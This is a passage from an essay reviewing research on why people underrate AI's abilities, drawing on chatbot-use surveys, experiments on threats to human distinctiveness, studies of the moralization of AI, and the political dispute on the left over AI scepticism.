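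Whether people think AI can be creative also depends partly on how they define creativity. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may count any new combination of ideas as creative, while others require intention or lived experience. Two people could read the same AI-written poem, agree on how good it is, and still disagree about whether AI can be creative.

A survey on consciousness found a similar disagreement about what a job requires. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view. Most of the public thought AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. There was no ability on the list that a majority of researchers thought required it. The public's median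 estimate of the chance that any AI already had such experience was 5 per cent.

Put those two beliefs together and it follows that AI can't be a good therapist. There is nothing wrong with the logic, and no wish has to enter into it. This may be one reason why therapy came last in YouGov's table. The weak point is the premise that therapy requires feelings, and anyone can test it by comparing how patients fare with human and AI therapists. A person who kept the conclusion after such a comparison had gone the other way would be much closer to capability denial. (Dreksler and colleagues did not ask where the premise comes from, so a wish could still have entered at that stage.)

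### Little use, weak products and old impressions

People may underrate AI because they have barely used it, rather than because of motivated denial. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 per cent of the 5,119 American adults Pew surveyed in February 2026 said they never used chatbots. Among those aged 65 and over, 77 per cent said so. But use is growing quickly. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) puts the share who had used chatbots at 33 per cent in 2024 and 49 per cent in 2026.

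Estimates of non-use depend heavily on the wording. NORC (2026) found that 38 per cent of Americans had never used AI in their personal lives as of November 2025, while only 30 per cent said they never used "AI tools" in YouGov's August 2025 poll. Some people who use AI every week evidently don't think of what they use as a chatbot.

Pew offered the non-users five possible reasons:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
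|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Worried about personal information | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% minor, 14% in all |

Of the reasons people gave for not using chatbots, only distrust of their accuracy is a claim about what AI can do. It is a major reason for 45 per cent of the 51 per cent of adults who don't use chatbots, or about 23 per cent of all adults. Many of them have a point, since chatbots do invent things, and Gottfried and colleagues did not separate people who think chatbots make mistakes from those who think chatbots are useless. Hardly anyone said they feared other people's judgement. This is only slight evidence against the idea that social pressure keeps people away from AI, because people don't always notice or admit to such pressure.

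*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that between 63 and 70 per cent of British respondents at least somewhat trusted information from language models about subjects such as health, elections and the law. Most also said they were concerned about the risks, so people can be concerned about AI and still believe that it can answer questions.

Even people who use AI may know only its weaker products. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many users realised, since people assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest. He quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" in online videos while the best coding model OpenAI sold successfully restructured an entire code base in an hour. Karpathy thought AI had improved fastest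 in areas such as programming because a computer can check the answers automatically during training, and because businesses pay well for the results. Someone who uses a free chatbot to plan dinner sees little of this improvement, so if they say AI is unimpressive, they may be accurately describing the AI they have used.

In YouGov's July 2026 poll, frequent users rated AI higher than people who rarely or never use it on all three kinds of question. Using AI may have taught them what it can do. But people who already thought highly of AI may have used it more, or something else, such as a liking for gadgets, may have led people both to use AI and to rate it highly. A single poll isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time or, better, pick non-users at random and give them a good model for a few months.

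*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* comes closer to such a test. In this 2025 experiment, people judged whether others were lying and saw an AI's verdicts, which were less accurate for some participants than for others. Those who saw the less accurate AI were more inclined, by 0.31 standard deviations, to believe that AI performs worse than the average human. In a random pair with one participant from each group, the one who saw the less accurate AI would have the lower opinion of AI about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. So a bad experience with AI does lower people's estimates of it, but in this case not by much.

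In YouGov's August 2025 poll, older people used AI less than younger people but expected more of it, the opposite of what the exposure theory predicts. Among those aged 65 and over, 41 per cent said they never used AI tools, compared with 21 per cent of those under 30. Yet 52 per cent of the older group expected AI to be better than professionals at creating software within a decade, compared with 33 per cent of the younger group. The older group also expected more of AI in translation (65 per cent to 43), scientific research (41 to 23) and medical diagnosis (37 to 26). These are forecasts rather than judgements of current AI, and each group had fewer than 300 people, but the gaps are too large and consistent for lack of use to explain. Young people have most of their careers ahead of them, and so more reason to hope that AI won't be able to do their jobs. They may also have seen chatbots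 fail more often. The poll doesn't show which explanation is right.

More use doesn't guarantee a more accurate opinion. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people predicted they would use AI on 33 per cent of tasks, but participants actually used it on 47 per cent. On the easy versions, the figures were 20 and 38 per cent, and the study found no evidence that AI saved time or effort. Frequent users' enthusiasm may therefore be partly misplaced. The result is also a reason to be careful with any poll that relies on self-reported AI use.

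People can also have a motive for avoiding exposure to AI. Two-thirds of the non-users in Pew's survey thought they were unlikely to try a chatbot in the next year. Most of them are probably just uninterested, but someone who would rather not know what AI can do can easily avoid finding out by not using it. Such avoidance falls somewhere between denial and innocent ignorance.

### Beliefs checked against results

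Very few surveys compare what people believe about AI with what it can actually do. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence attempted this with a quiz of 1,547 American adults. Only 16 per cent passed, according to Cosmic Log's *Are you illiterate about AI?* (2021). *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* reports that several of the most common mistakes were overestimates. The quiz marked 79 per cent of people wrong for believing that AI could write basic software by itself, and 64 per cent for believing that it could transcribe conversations as well as an adult.

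The quiz's answer key is now badly out of date, at least on software, and some of its answers were doubtful even at the time. Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, wasn't sure how to answer a true-or-false question about whether AI could read chest X-rays as well as a radiologist, though he had helped to write a study on the subject. Arguably, AI could do so in the laboratory but not in a hospital.

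By 2026 the public had begun to underestimate AI's ability at software tasks, at least in forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May of that year. Members of the public forecast when an AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Their median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts. They also forecast the longest task that AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. Their median was three hours, close to the experts' 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at three hours and six minutes.

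The public and the experts were about equally wrong on the near future but differed on the longer run. The public's two medians imply that going from three hours to eight, which is fewer than one and a half doublings, would take about ten years. METR's figures were doubling every few months. By late 2026, the METR-based estimates in Naam's critique ranged from roughly six to nine hours, depending on the company.

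People who wanted AI to be weak had as much reason to underestimate the December figure as to predict a late date for eight-hour tasks, but they didn't underestimate it. More likely, they just expected slow progress, as the computer scientists in Rosenberg's survey probably did.

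## Threats to the sense of being uniquely human

YouGov's July 2026 poll gave little sign that most people deny AI's abilities out of personal pride. But a person can admit that a chatbot reasons better than they do and still hate the idea that it reasons better than humans in general. Psychologists who study AI as a threat to identity have mostly looked at this broader pride in belonging to a species with unique abilities.

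Researchers usually start from social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s to explain hostility between groups of people. The theory holds that people get part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to and understand those groups partly by contrast with others. If another group becomes too similar, membership means less. Psychologists call the resulting feeling distinctiveness threat, a kind of identity threat, which is the sense that something endangers a valued view of oneself or one's group.

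Applied to AI, the theory treats humanity as the group and machines as the outsiders. When a machine shows an ability that people had thought of as human, they feel that humans have become less distinct and try to restore the difference. Members of an ordinary group might compete with their rivals or leave for a better group. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025), a paper in BMC Psychology, argues that such practical responses will have limited success against AI because machines will keep acquiring human abilities. Since people also can't leave humanity, they are more likely to change how they think about the comparison, which psychologists call social creativity.

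Imagine a translator who learns that AI translates novels well. She might decide that kindness matters more than language, or that translation was always rather mechanical. She might refuse to have anything to do with AI. Or she might insist that the translations are bad. Only insisting that they are bad would be capability denial. There would be little point in deciding that kindness matters more unless she believed, at least privately, that the machine could translate. (She also has a job to protect, which is a separate motive.)

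### Valuing other traits more

The best-known experiments on this are by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who ran five studies with 5,111 participants for *The AI Effect* (2023). Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes how the project began. The program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players at the board game Go, and Santoro and Monin noticed that people who discussed the news often sounded defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do. The two psychologists wondered whether people would change their idea of what makes someone human. They drew up a list of 20 traits, ten of which they thought AI shared:

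| Shared with AI | Distinctive to humans |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humour |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
| Recognising faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
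| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

To check their list of 20 traits, Santoro and Monin asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, by a little on the shared traits and by a lot on the distinctive ones. They rated humans higher even at doing computations, though a calculator outperforms any person. Some may have felt that a machine doesn't really compute unless it understands the numbers. Still, this is the closest result to capability denial in the project, and it came from a survey meant only to sort the traits, before Santoro and Monin had tried to threaten anyone's sense of being uniquely human.

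In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 traits was to being human. People who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits, such as morality and relationships, as more essential than did people who had read about trees. Santoro and Monin call this the AI Effect. In further experiments, they tested whether any humanlike thing would produce it and whether participants were guessing what the researchers hoped to see. The effect appeared even when they only mentioned that AI was improving.

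They had also predicted that people would downgrade the traits that AI shares, but this did not happen. People who had just read about AI's progress rated love as more essential to being human than other participants did, and rated logic and language as equally essential. This is revaluation rather than denial, and it may even make denial less necessary, since someone who thinks love is what counts can more easily accept that a machine is good at logic. But the experiment could hardly have detected denial, because participants rated what matters about humans, not what AI can do.

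This result may reflect a comparison rather than a motive. People who have just read about AI may take "essential to being human" to mean "what separates us from AI", just as a Canadian who has just read about the United States will probably describe Canada by how it differs, even without feeling threatened. But this can't easily explain the whole pattern. Trees don't use logic or language, so people who had just read about trees should have rated those traits higher than people who had read about AI, but they didn't.

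Other researchers have found much the same revaluation. In a preliminary study, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, found that a Go champion's defeat by an AI threatened people's view of humans as rational and refined. In their later studies, participants prompted to compare humans with machines were more inclined to call traits such as emotional responsiveness uniquely human, and rated humans as further above machines on such traits. This response comes closer to denial than anything in Santoro and Monin's main experiment, because it involves a judgement about what machines can do as well as about what matters. The judgement was fair in 2020, but anyone making it today about a chatbot's replies to people in distress would need to check it against those replies.

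In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became famous, and ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025) partly answer this question with four studies of generative AI in *Unity without uniformity*. Reminding people of generative AI still led them to stress the mental qualities that set humans apart, especially if they already held human-centred beliefs. A motive to defend human superiority would produce this difference, since it would be stronger in people who care more about that superiority. But such people may also have different beliefs about what machines are, which could produce the difference without any such motive.

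When jobs are at stake, people seem to be more practical about which abilities they emphasise. PsyPost's *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* reports on nine studies in which the threat of automation led people to emphasise their creativity. Competition from foreign workers did not have this effect. People did not also emphasise teamwork and communication, as they should have if they were simply retreating to whatever they thought machines couldn't do. The lead author, Gamez-Djokic, thinks they saw creativity as a skill that would become more important alongside AI. Participants still favoured creativity after being reminded that generative AI can be creative too. They may have refused to believe the reminder, but Gamez-Djokic's explanation does not require that.

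### Deciding that the ability matters less

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* reports the downgrading that Santoro and Monin expected but didn't find. Its three experiments, with 920 people in China, concerned *agency*, the capacity to think and act. In the first, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT (the paper uses "robot" loosely) had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another 80 read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and 80 read nothing. All then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

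The average was 4.65 for people who had read about ChatGPT, 5.01 for those who had read nothing and 5.20 for those who had read about the Roomba. The gap between the ChatGPT and Roomba groups was 0.59 standard deviations, a moderate effect. All three averages were above the midpoint of 4, so even the ChatGPT group leaned towards thinking that agency was more essential for humans.

The researchers attribute the conflict with Santoro and Monin to the choice of traits. People have long associated computation and the detection of sounds with machines, so the importance of those traits to being human could not fall much. This is only partly convincing, because Santoro and Monin's list of shared traits also included logic, language and communication. A simpler explanation is the researchers' rating scale, which put humans and robots at opposite ends. Planning is more essential to ChatGPT than to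 a robot vacuum cleaner, so someone who had just read about ChatGPT could choose a number nearer the robot end without considering planning any less essential to humans. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans and found no drop in the importance of shared traits.

Some people don't defend the boundary between humans and AI. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) reports a study in which participants rated their own ability to act and to feel, and how uniquely human these abilities were, before and after seeing answers from a language model. Afterwards, they rated their own abilities higher but thought them less uniquely human. In a Substack post with the same title, the developmental psychologist pilyoung gives the number of participants as 133 and suggests that a protective mechanism lets people play down ChatGPT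 when they compare it with themselves. That may be so, but people who answer the same questions twice can also change their answers for more ordinary reasons. The theory is also harder to reconcile with participants' view of feeling as less uniquely human, because people defending human distinctiveness should have held on to feeling above all, as Santoro and Monin's participants did.

Research on robots with social and emotional skills raises a similar difficulty for social identity theory, which predicts that people will work hardest to distinguish themselves from the machines most like them. In this research, people drew the contrast only with a machine that was plainly different. According to *AI-induced dehumanization*, robots with these skills lead people to see something like a human mind in a machine, and then to judge actual people, particularly employees, as less human. PsyPost's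 *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes an experiment in which this effect reversed when a dancing robot supposedly also had X-ray and infrared vision. People who saw that robot judged other people to be more human.

### How threatened people feel

Santoro and Monin's argument depends on people feeling threatened when they read about AI and revaluing human traits as a result. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* tries to measure this feeling of threat. In the second experiment, 350 people read the text about ChatGPT or the one about the Roomba, then rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7, including one that robots blur the boundary between humans and machines. The ChatGPT readers averaged 5.10 and the Roomba readers 4.09. A statistical analysis suggested that this difference accounted for some of the drop in the importance of agency, but the estimate was small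 (−0.082, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.179 to −0.008).

It is good evidence that hearing about capable machines makes people think the boundary between humans and machines is fading, but not that this bothers them. Someone who looks forward to machines with minds would agree with the statement about blurred boundaries at least as strongly as someone who dreads them, and both would score as threatened.

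In a third experiment, the researchers tried to change the feeling of threat directly. They told 330 people about advances in robots' agency. They then told half of them that the robots' behaviour was enough to establish humanlike agency, and the others that it wasn't, because the mechanisms behind it are fundamentally different. Threat scores averaged 5.66 in the first group and 4.02 in the second. The effect on how essential agency seemed was much smaller, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.034). This effect is also hard to attribute to the feeling of threat, because the two texts told people different things about what robots are.

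The group that scored 4.02 had read about how far robots had advanced, but after learning that robots work differently inside, they felt about as secure as the people in the earlier experiment who had read about a vacuum cleaner. An argument that a machine doesn't really think can evidently be comforting. That gives people a reason to want such an argument to be true, but the result doesn't show that anyone accepts one for that reason.

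If AI's ability threatens people, watching it fail should comfort them too. *When the Source Is Artificial* (Gabbiadini, Manfredi et al., 2026) tested this with 138 people in Italy, most of them women. Each participant watched a nine-second video of a basketball and a hoop. In the good version, the ball went cleanly through the hoop, and the researchers told some participants that OpenAI's video generator Sora had made the video and others that a professional had. In the bad AI version, the ball passed through the rim in a way no real ball could, while the bad human version was shaky and pixelated.

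People who thought AI had made their video scored 4.20 out of 7 on identity threat, compared with 3.53 for people who thought a human had. They also reported more negative emotion about who had made it (2.65 against 1.88). But they were not reliably more worried about jobs and resources, which suggests they were reacting to something other than unemployment. The impossible basketball made no detectable difference to any of these scores.

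Seeing the AI make a mistake didn't seem to make people feel better in this study, which is weak evidence against the common idea that people dwell on AI's mistakes for comfort. With about 35 people per version, Gabbiadini and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect, and one glitch in a nine-second video may not comfort someone who expects the next model to fix it.

### Keeping away from the machine

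People who feel threatened by AI could also avoid it. Gabbiadini and colleagues found that participants' intentions to use AI tools were about the same whoever had supposedly made the video. But they did find an indirect link. People who believed AI had made the video felt more negative emotion, people with more negative emotion were more anxious about dealing with AI, and more anxious people were less keen to use it. Identity threat did not predict intentions once the analysis accounted for this anxiety. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed this order of events, since participants reported the emotion, threat and anxiety in a single sitting.

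*Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, by Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis, concludes that people avoid new technology because they believe they are in a zero-sum contest with machines, where whatever one side gains the other loses. The paper combines two representative surveys, three experiments and a field study on social media, with 39,004 participants in all. Most respondents thought that when a technology becomes more autonomous, meaning better able to start and carry out actions by itself, people become less autonomous.

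The researchers regard the zero-sum belief about autonomy as a mistake, or at least as one that ignores the possibility that both the product and its user gain. *Zero-Sum Beliefs in Autonomy Influence Consumer Perception and Use of Autonomous Products* (Goergen, Nyilasy and de Bellis, 2023), an earlier presentation of the project, points out that autonomous products save their owners time and free them from chores. But a self-driving car that gives its owner a free hour also takes over decisions about how to drive. Whether the owner gains or loses autonomy depends on whether he cares about the free time or the control, so some aversion to autonomous products is reasonable.

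A person who worries that a machine will take decisions away from him must think that it can make them, and may well overrate it, so his worry also isn't denial of its capabilities. Nyilasy and colleagues reduced aversion by challenging the idea that autonomy is a fixed quantity and by aligning the technology's goals with people's own, which fits this reading. Neither remedy involves showing people that the technology works, which one would try first with someone who doubted its abilities.

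### Denying the ability

Only one project claims to have found that people deny AI's competence when it threatens their identity as humans. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), a poster at the Association for Psychological Science's convention in Barcelona, reports ten studies of zero-sum beliefs about humans and AI. According to Wang, such beliefs make AI seem a greater threat to human identity, and people defend themselves through "competence denial" and "identification refusal", which presumably means declining to see oneself as having anything in common with AI. Together, these defences lead people to avoid AI.

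The only published account of Wang's study appears to be a two-sentence abstract with no sample sizes, measures or effects, so it is weak evidence. The term "competence denial" is especially hard to interpret without knowing what participants saw. It would be capability denial if participants who felt threatened saw an AI do a task well and still called it incompetent, but a low rating of AI's competence in general could be honest doubt or ignorance.

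Wang reports that zero-sum beliefs had a stronger effect on aversion to AI when AI was superior and when the task was one that humans and AI share, and a weaker effect when the task was dangerous. A lack of information would not easily explain this pattern. People who were merely unsure whether AI worked should have become less averse to it as it got better. People defending their place should have minded a superior machine more, but been fairly happy to let it do dangerous work. However, the abstract describes only changes in the effect on aversion, so it leaves unclear whether denial itself changed in the same way.

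*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* provides some evidence that denial is not the usual reaction, although that was not what the study set out to test. To check that the study's texts had worked, participants were asked how much agency robots have. Those who had read a text describing ChatGPT's agency as remarkable gave an average rating of 5.18 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for those who had read nothing. So they largely believed the text, even though such news is supposed to threaten people.

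People who had read about the Roomba gave 3.06. The unflattering text therefore moved opinion by 1.35 points and the flattering one by only 0.77. A reluctance to believe good news about machines could explain this difference, but so could several other things. For example, the unflattering text may have been more persuasive, or it may just have made people think of vacuum cleaners when they answered.

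There is therefore decent evidence that news of capable machines makes people feel that the boundary between humans and machines is fading, and that it usually leads them to emphasize the traits they still consider uniquely human. The further claim that these reactions lead people to deny what machines can do rests mainly on Wang's abstract.

If valuing human traits more highly and denying AI's capabilities both relieve the same threat to human distinctiveness, people who have already done one should have less need to do the other. A researcher could test this by asking half of the participants to write about why humour, love and friendship matter to being human, and the other half to write about trees. Both groups would then watch an AI's programs run and estimate how many of the next hundred will work, with payment for accuracy. If both groups guessed too low, and the group that wrote about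 trees guessed lower, that threat would be a good explanation. If both groups gave the same low estimate, the researcher should probably consider a different motive, or none.

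## Moral opposition and political loyalty

People who think AI is morally wrong have a motive for doubting its abilities that has little to do with pride in being human. Take an illustrator who believes that the makers of image generators stole the pictures they trained on. She can say that AI pictures are good and that nobody should use them, but then her principles put her at a disadvantage to less scrupulous rivals, who will work faster. If AI pictures are bad, she loses nothing by refusing to use them. It would be comfortable for her to believe that AI doesn't work, and if Kunda's theory is right, she would have little trouble doing so, because she can remember plenty of AI-drawn hands with six fingers.

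Even without such an incentive, people tend to think that a thing they dislike is bad in every respect. Psychologists call this the horn effect, after the halo effect, which makes attractive people seem clever. Someone angry about how much water data centres use may come to think less of AI's translations, even if he has no stake in their quality.

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) studied a related bias, in which people doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the usual remedy. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes their experiment on climate change. Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy to address the warming. When the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22 per cent of the Republicans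 believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for example through green technology, 55 per cent did. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

Liberals did something similar with crime. When the proposed answer to violent home break-ins was looser gun control, supporters of strict control were more likely to play down how common such break-ins are.

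The result looks like motivated reasoning because a policy proposal is no evidence about how much the planet will warm, though the proposal may be evidence about who made the forecast. A Republican who sees a carbon tax attached to a forecast may suspect that a campaigner wrote it. Tappin and colleagues found this kind of problem in other experiments. The samples were also small, with 120 to 188 people from both parties. If 40 Republicans read each version, chance alone could move the 33-point gap by about 20 points in either direction.

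Larger studies of climate messages suggest that effects of this size are unusual. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and party made little difference to how persuasive the messages were. The study measured environmental attitudes and behaviour rather than belief in one forecast, so its figures cannot be compared directly with Campbell and Kay's.

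Solution aversion could affect beliefs about AI in more than one political direction. A trade unionist may deny that AI can do a paralegal's work because the claim could be used to justify sacking paralegals, and a libertarian may deny that AI can help somebody build a weapon because the claim could be used to justify licensing AI companies. A researcher could test the trade unionist's case by showing people the same evidence of a model's legal skill, then telling half that law firms plan layoffs and the other half that they plan a shorter working week on full pay.

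### How people moralize AI

Moralization means turning a practical question into one of right and wrong. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026), the main study of this for AI, begins by measuring moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, a coauthor, says in a summary reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* that the study covered 69,890 headlines and that AI ranked above both genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and vaccines, though at a comparable level. The sharpest rise in moral language came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. However, headlines show how journalists write, and their readers may not see AI in the same moral terms.

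The researchers therefore surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Outright opponents were a minority, from 6 to 44 per cent of participants. Most of these opponents showed consequence insensitivity, saying they would still object even if AI proved safe and beneficial. Most also believed that a little is as wrong as a lot (quantity insensitivity) and that it is wrong for everyone, everywhere (universalism).

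These majorities are of opponents only, who were a minority of participants. If opponents are 44 per cent of participants, a bare majority of them is about 22 per cent of the whole sample, and if they are 6 per cent, it is about 3 per cent. In an early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits when judging three of the four uses of AI (art, companionship and legal AI), but not when judging chatbots.

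The researchers then asked whether people judged each use separately. They used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that looks for hidden variables behind patterns of answers. A model with one hidden variable treats each answer as

answer about use j = a_j + λ_j × M + error

where a_j is the typical answer about that use, M is the person's overall moral stance on AI, and λ_j measures how strongly that stance affects the answer. This model described the data best. People who condemned AI art, for instance, also tended to condemn AI in law. Yet when the researchers asked opponents for their reasons, they typically gave practical ones. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues conclude that a general moral sentiment explains the opposition better than separate judgements of risk and benefit do. Inzlicht is blunter in his summary. If someone gives three reasons to oppose AI and each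 dissolves under mild scrutiny, he writes, "You’re watching someone feel."

A single factor isn't enough to support that claim. Someone who has concluded that AI companies took people's work without permission has one considered reason to oppose all four uses, and so does someone who doesn't trust the companies with private data. Either reason could produce a single factor without any gut feeling. The model shows that the answers go together, but not whether the feeling or the reason came first. People can also have both principled and practical objections, and mention the practical ones because they expect a stranger to find them more persuasive.

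Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether views of AI are so uniform. *Conditional Values* (2026), which compares attitudes to AI with people's wider values, notes that research increasingly finds multiple dimensions in these attitudes. It also found both supporters and opponents of AI among people with similar broad values. These findings don't directly contradict the single factor, because an attitude can include more than moral judgement, but they are a reason not to guess someone's opinion of AI from their general outlook.

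The moralization study also tested behaviour by inviting earlier participants back, some after 75 days and some after 573, for a task in which using AI would benefit them. Each additional standard deviation in a person's earlier moralization score was associated with 42 per cent lower AI use. Because the scores came so long before the task, people can't have made up their moral views to justify what they did in it. Something else, such as a general distrust of technology, could still have caused both the moral views and the lower AI use.

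The study measured opposition to AI and use of it, not beliefs about what AI can do. A participant who turned down useful help may have known that it was useful. To find out whether moral opponents also deny AI's capabilities, the researchers would have to ask them how well the AI would do the task, preferably paying them for accurate answers.

### When it is reasonable to ignore the benefits

Moral opponents of AI can reply that the point of a principle is sometimes to ignore benefits. A man who refuses to buy a stolen bicycle won't change his mind when the thief lowers the price, and most people wouldn't call him irrational. He would be mistaken about the bicycle only if he insisted that it couldn't be ridden.

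*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) defends a principled objection to letting machines make important decisions about people. Conscience makes people spend longer on decisions with moral weight, partly because others can judge them for what they choose. A machine doesn't understand fairness or justice, and the people who run it can avoid guilt by blaming the program. An AI judge that made fewer mistakes than a human judge would answer the paper's separate complaint that machines can decide badly, which is a claim about ability, but it would not fully answer this objection.

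Some objections to AI combine a moral claim with a factual one. *Conditional Values* cites work by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), who found that people resist medical AI partly because they think it neglects what is unique about each patient. This could mean that AI misses details that matter for treatment, or that a sick person deserves another person's attention. Researchers can test the first claim by comparing diagnoses, but not the second. Patients may well mean both, and someone who starts with the moral claim can easily move to the factual one.

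*Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026) examines principled opposition to AI. Introducing the essay, Inzlicht agrees that such a stance could be reasonable, then asks whether it is. The title of Oldemburgo de Mello's earlier essay, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, raises a practical concern. Opponents need to know what AI can do even if their objection doesn't depend on it, because companies can easily dismiss a critic who gets the facts wrong.

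### The dispute on the left

In politics, people mostly accuse the left of denying AI's capabilities. In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans argues that the left has decided to hate, mock and ignore AI at the same time. He quotes four magazines (The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1) that describe chatbots as predicting words, processing patterns or rearranging old text. The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Kagan-Kans traces this view largely to the linguist Emily Bender and compares it to a favourite argument of climate sceptics, that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere. The figure is correct, but it doesn't show that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet.

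Several of Kagan-Kans's quotations are about whether chatbots understand anything rather than what they can do. His stronger example is n+1's prediction in autumn 2025 that AI's rapid improvement would stall. The growth in METR's time horizons over the next year shows that it didn't. But a failed forecast is denial only if its author had good evidence against it at the time, and Kagan-Kans himself says that the three models that changed the situation came out weeks later.

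Much of his explanation does not depend on motive. The technology industry had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, so people had reason to distrust it when it began promoting AI. The heads of AI companies say that AI might destroy the world but build it anyway, which makes them hard to believe. Researchers who expected fast progress tended to leave universities for companies, where they could get enough computing power. Academic publishing is slow, so papers often describe outdated models. People on the left tend to trust academics more than companies, so they hear mostly from sceptics.

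Kagan-Kans gives one example that fits Kahan's theory of group loyalty. When Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said he was posting less on the social network Bluesky because discussing AI there was so fraught, a left-wing journalist replied, "Maybe we can chase him off the goddamn earth too." Hostility like this can give people in the group a reason not to be impressed by AI, or at least not to admit it.

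Catherine Bracy, of the Californian campaign group TechEquity, agrees in *The Critics are Right* that the dismissive view is widespread on the left but thinks both sides make too much of whether it is correct. She writes that politically "it doesn’t really matter", because AI is already changing society. She considers dismissal a liability because a movement that calls AI unimportant can't convincingly tell people what AI is doing to their children, relationships and work. TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organisations whose campaign assumes that AI will have profound effects, so many people on the left do take it seriously.

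The technology journalist Brian Merchant rejects the accusation in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He points to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, successful local campaigns against data centres, and public support for the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023. He also wonders whether those who call the left ignorant want to change the terms of the debate. His evidence counts against the claim that the left is losing influence, but it doesn't show that the left is right about AI's abilities, because people can oppose a data centre whether or not they think AI works. Merchant's own complaint is largely about power. The podcast *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) presents his view that bosses use new technology as leverage to deskill and destabilise workers.

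Blix and Glimmer make a more radical criticism in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*. They define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something it can't, so calling a product hype is a technical claim. They think this distracts the left from asking who uses AI and for what. Their example is the American government's use of AI to search social media for foreign students whose visas it might cancel. Even if the system flags the wrong people, it frightens others into silence, and its unpredictability may even make it more effective. Similarly, an employer can hold down wages by threatening to replace workers with AI even if AI does the job worse, just as IKEA took much of the furniture market with cheaper goods that don't last as long.

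This also answers the conservative columnist Ross Douthat, who complains in *The left need sharper AI politics* that progressives dismiss AI as essentially useless while warning that fascists and plutocrats will use it to oppress the world. The two views are consistent if a bad tool can do a lot of harm. But Blix and Glimmer also make a technical claim when they call AI "inherently unsuited" to telling bullshit from anything else. They could test it by giving a model true and false statements to sort. Douthat is grateful that progressives often dismiss AI in the name of human exceptionalism, which suggests that the motive from the previous section may influence progressives here too.

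### Two camps or nine

A similar argument had broken out in December 2024, when the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer. He wrote that one camp believes AI "is fake and sucks", while the other, which includes him, believes it "is real and dangerous". He accused the first camp of fixating on AI's failures, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", and ignoring its successes. By then ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and Newton kept a growing file of unexpected uses of AI, including detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice.

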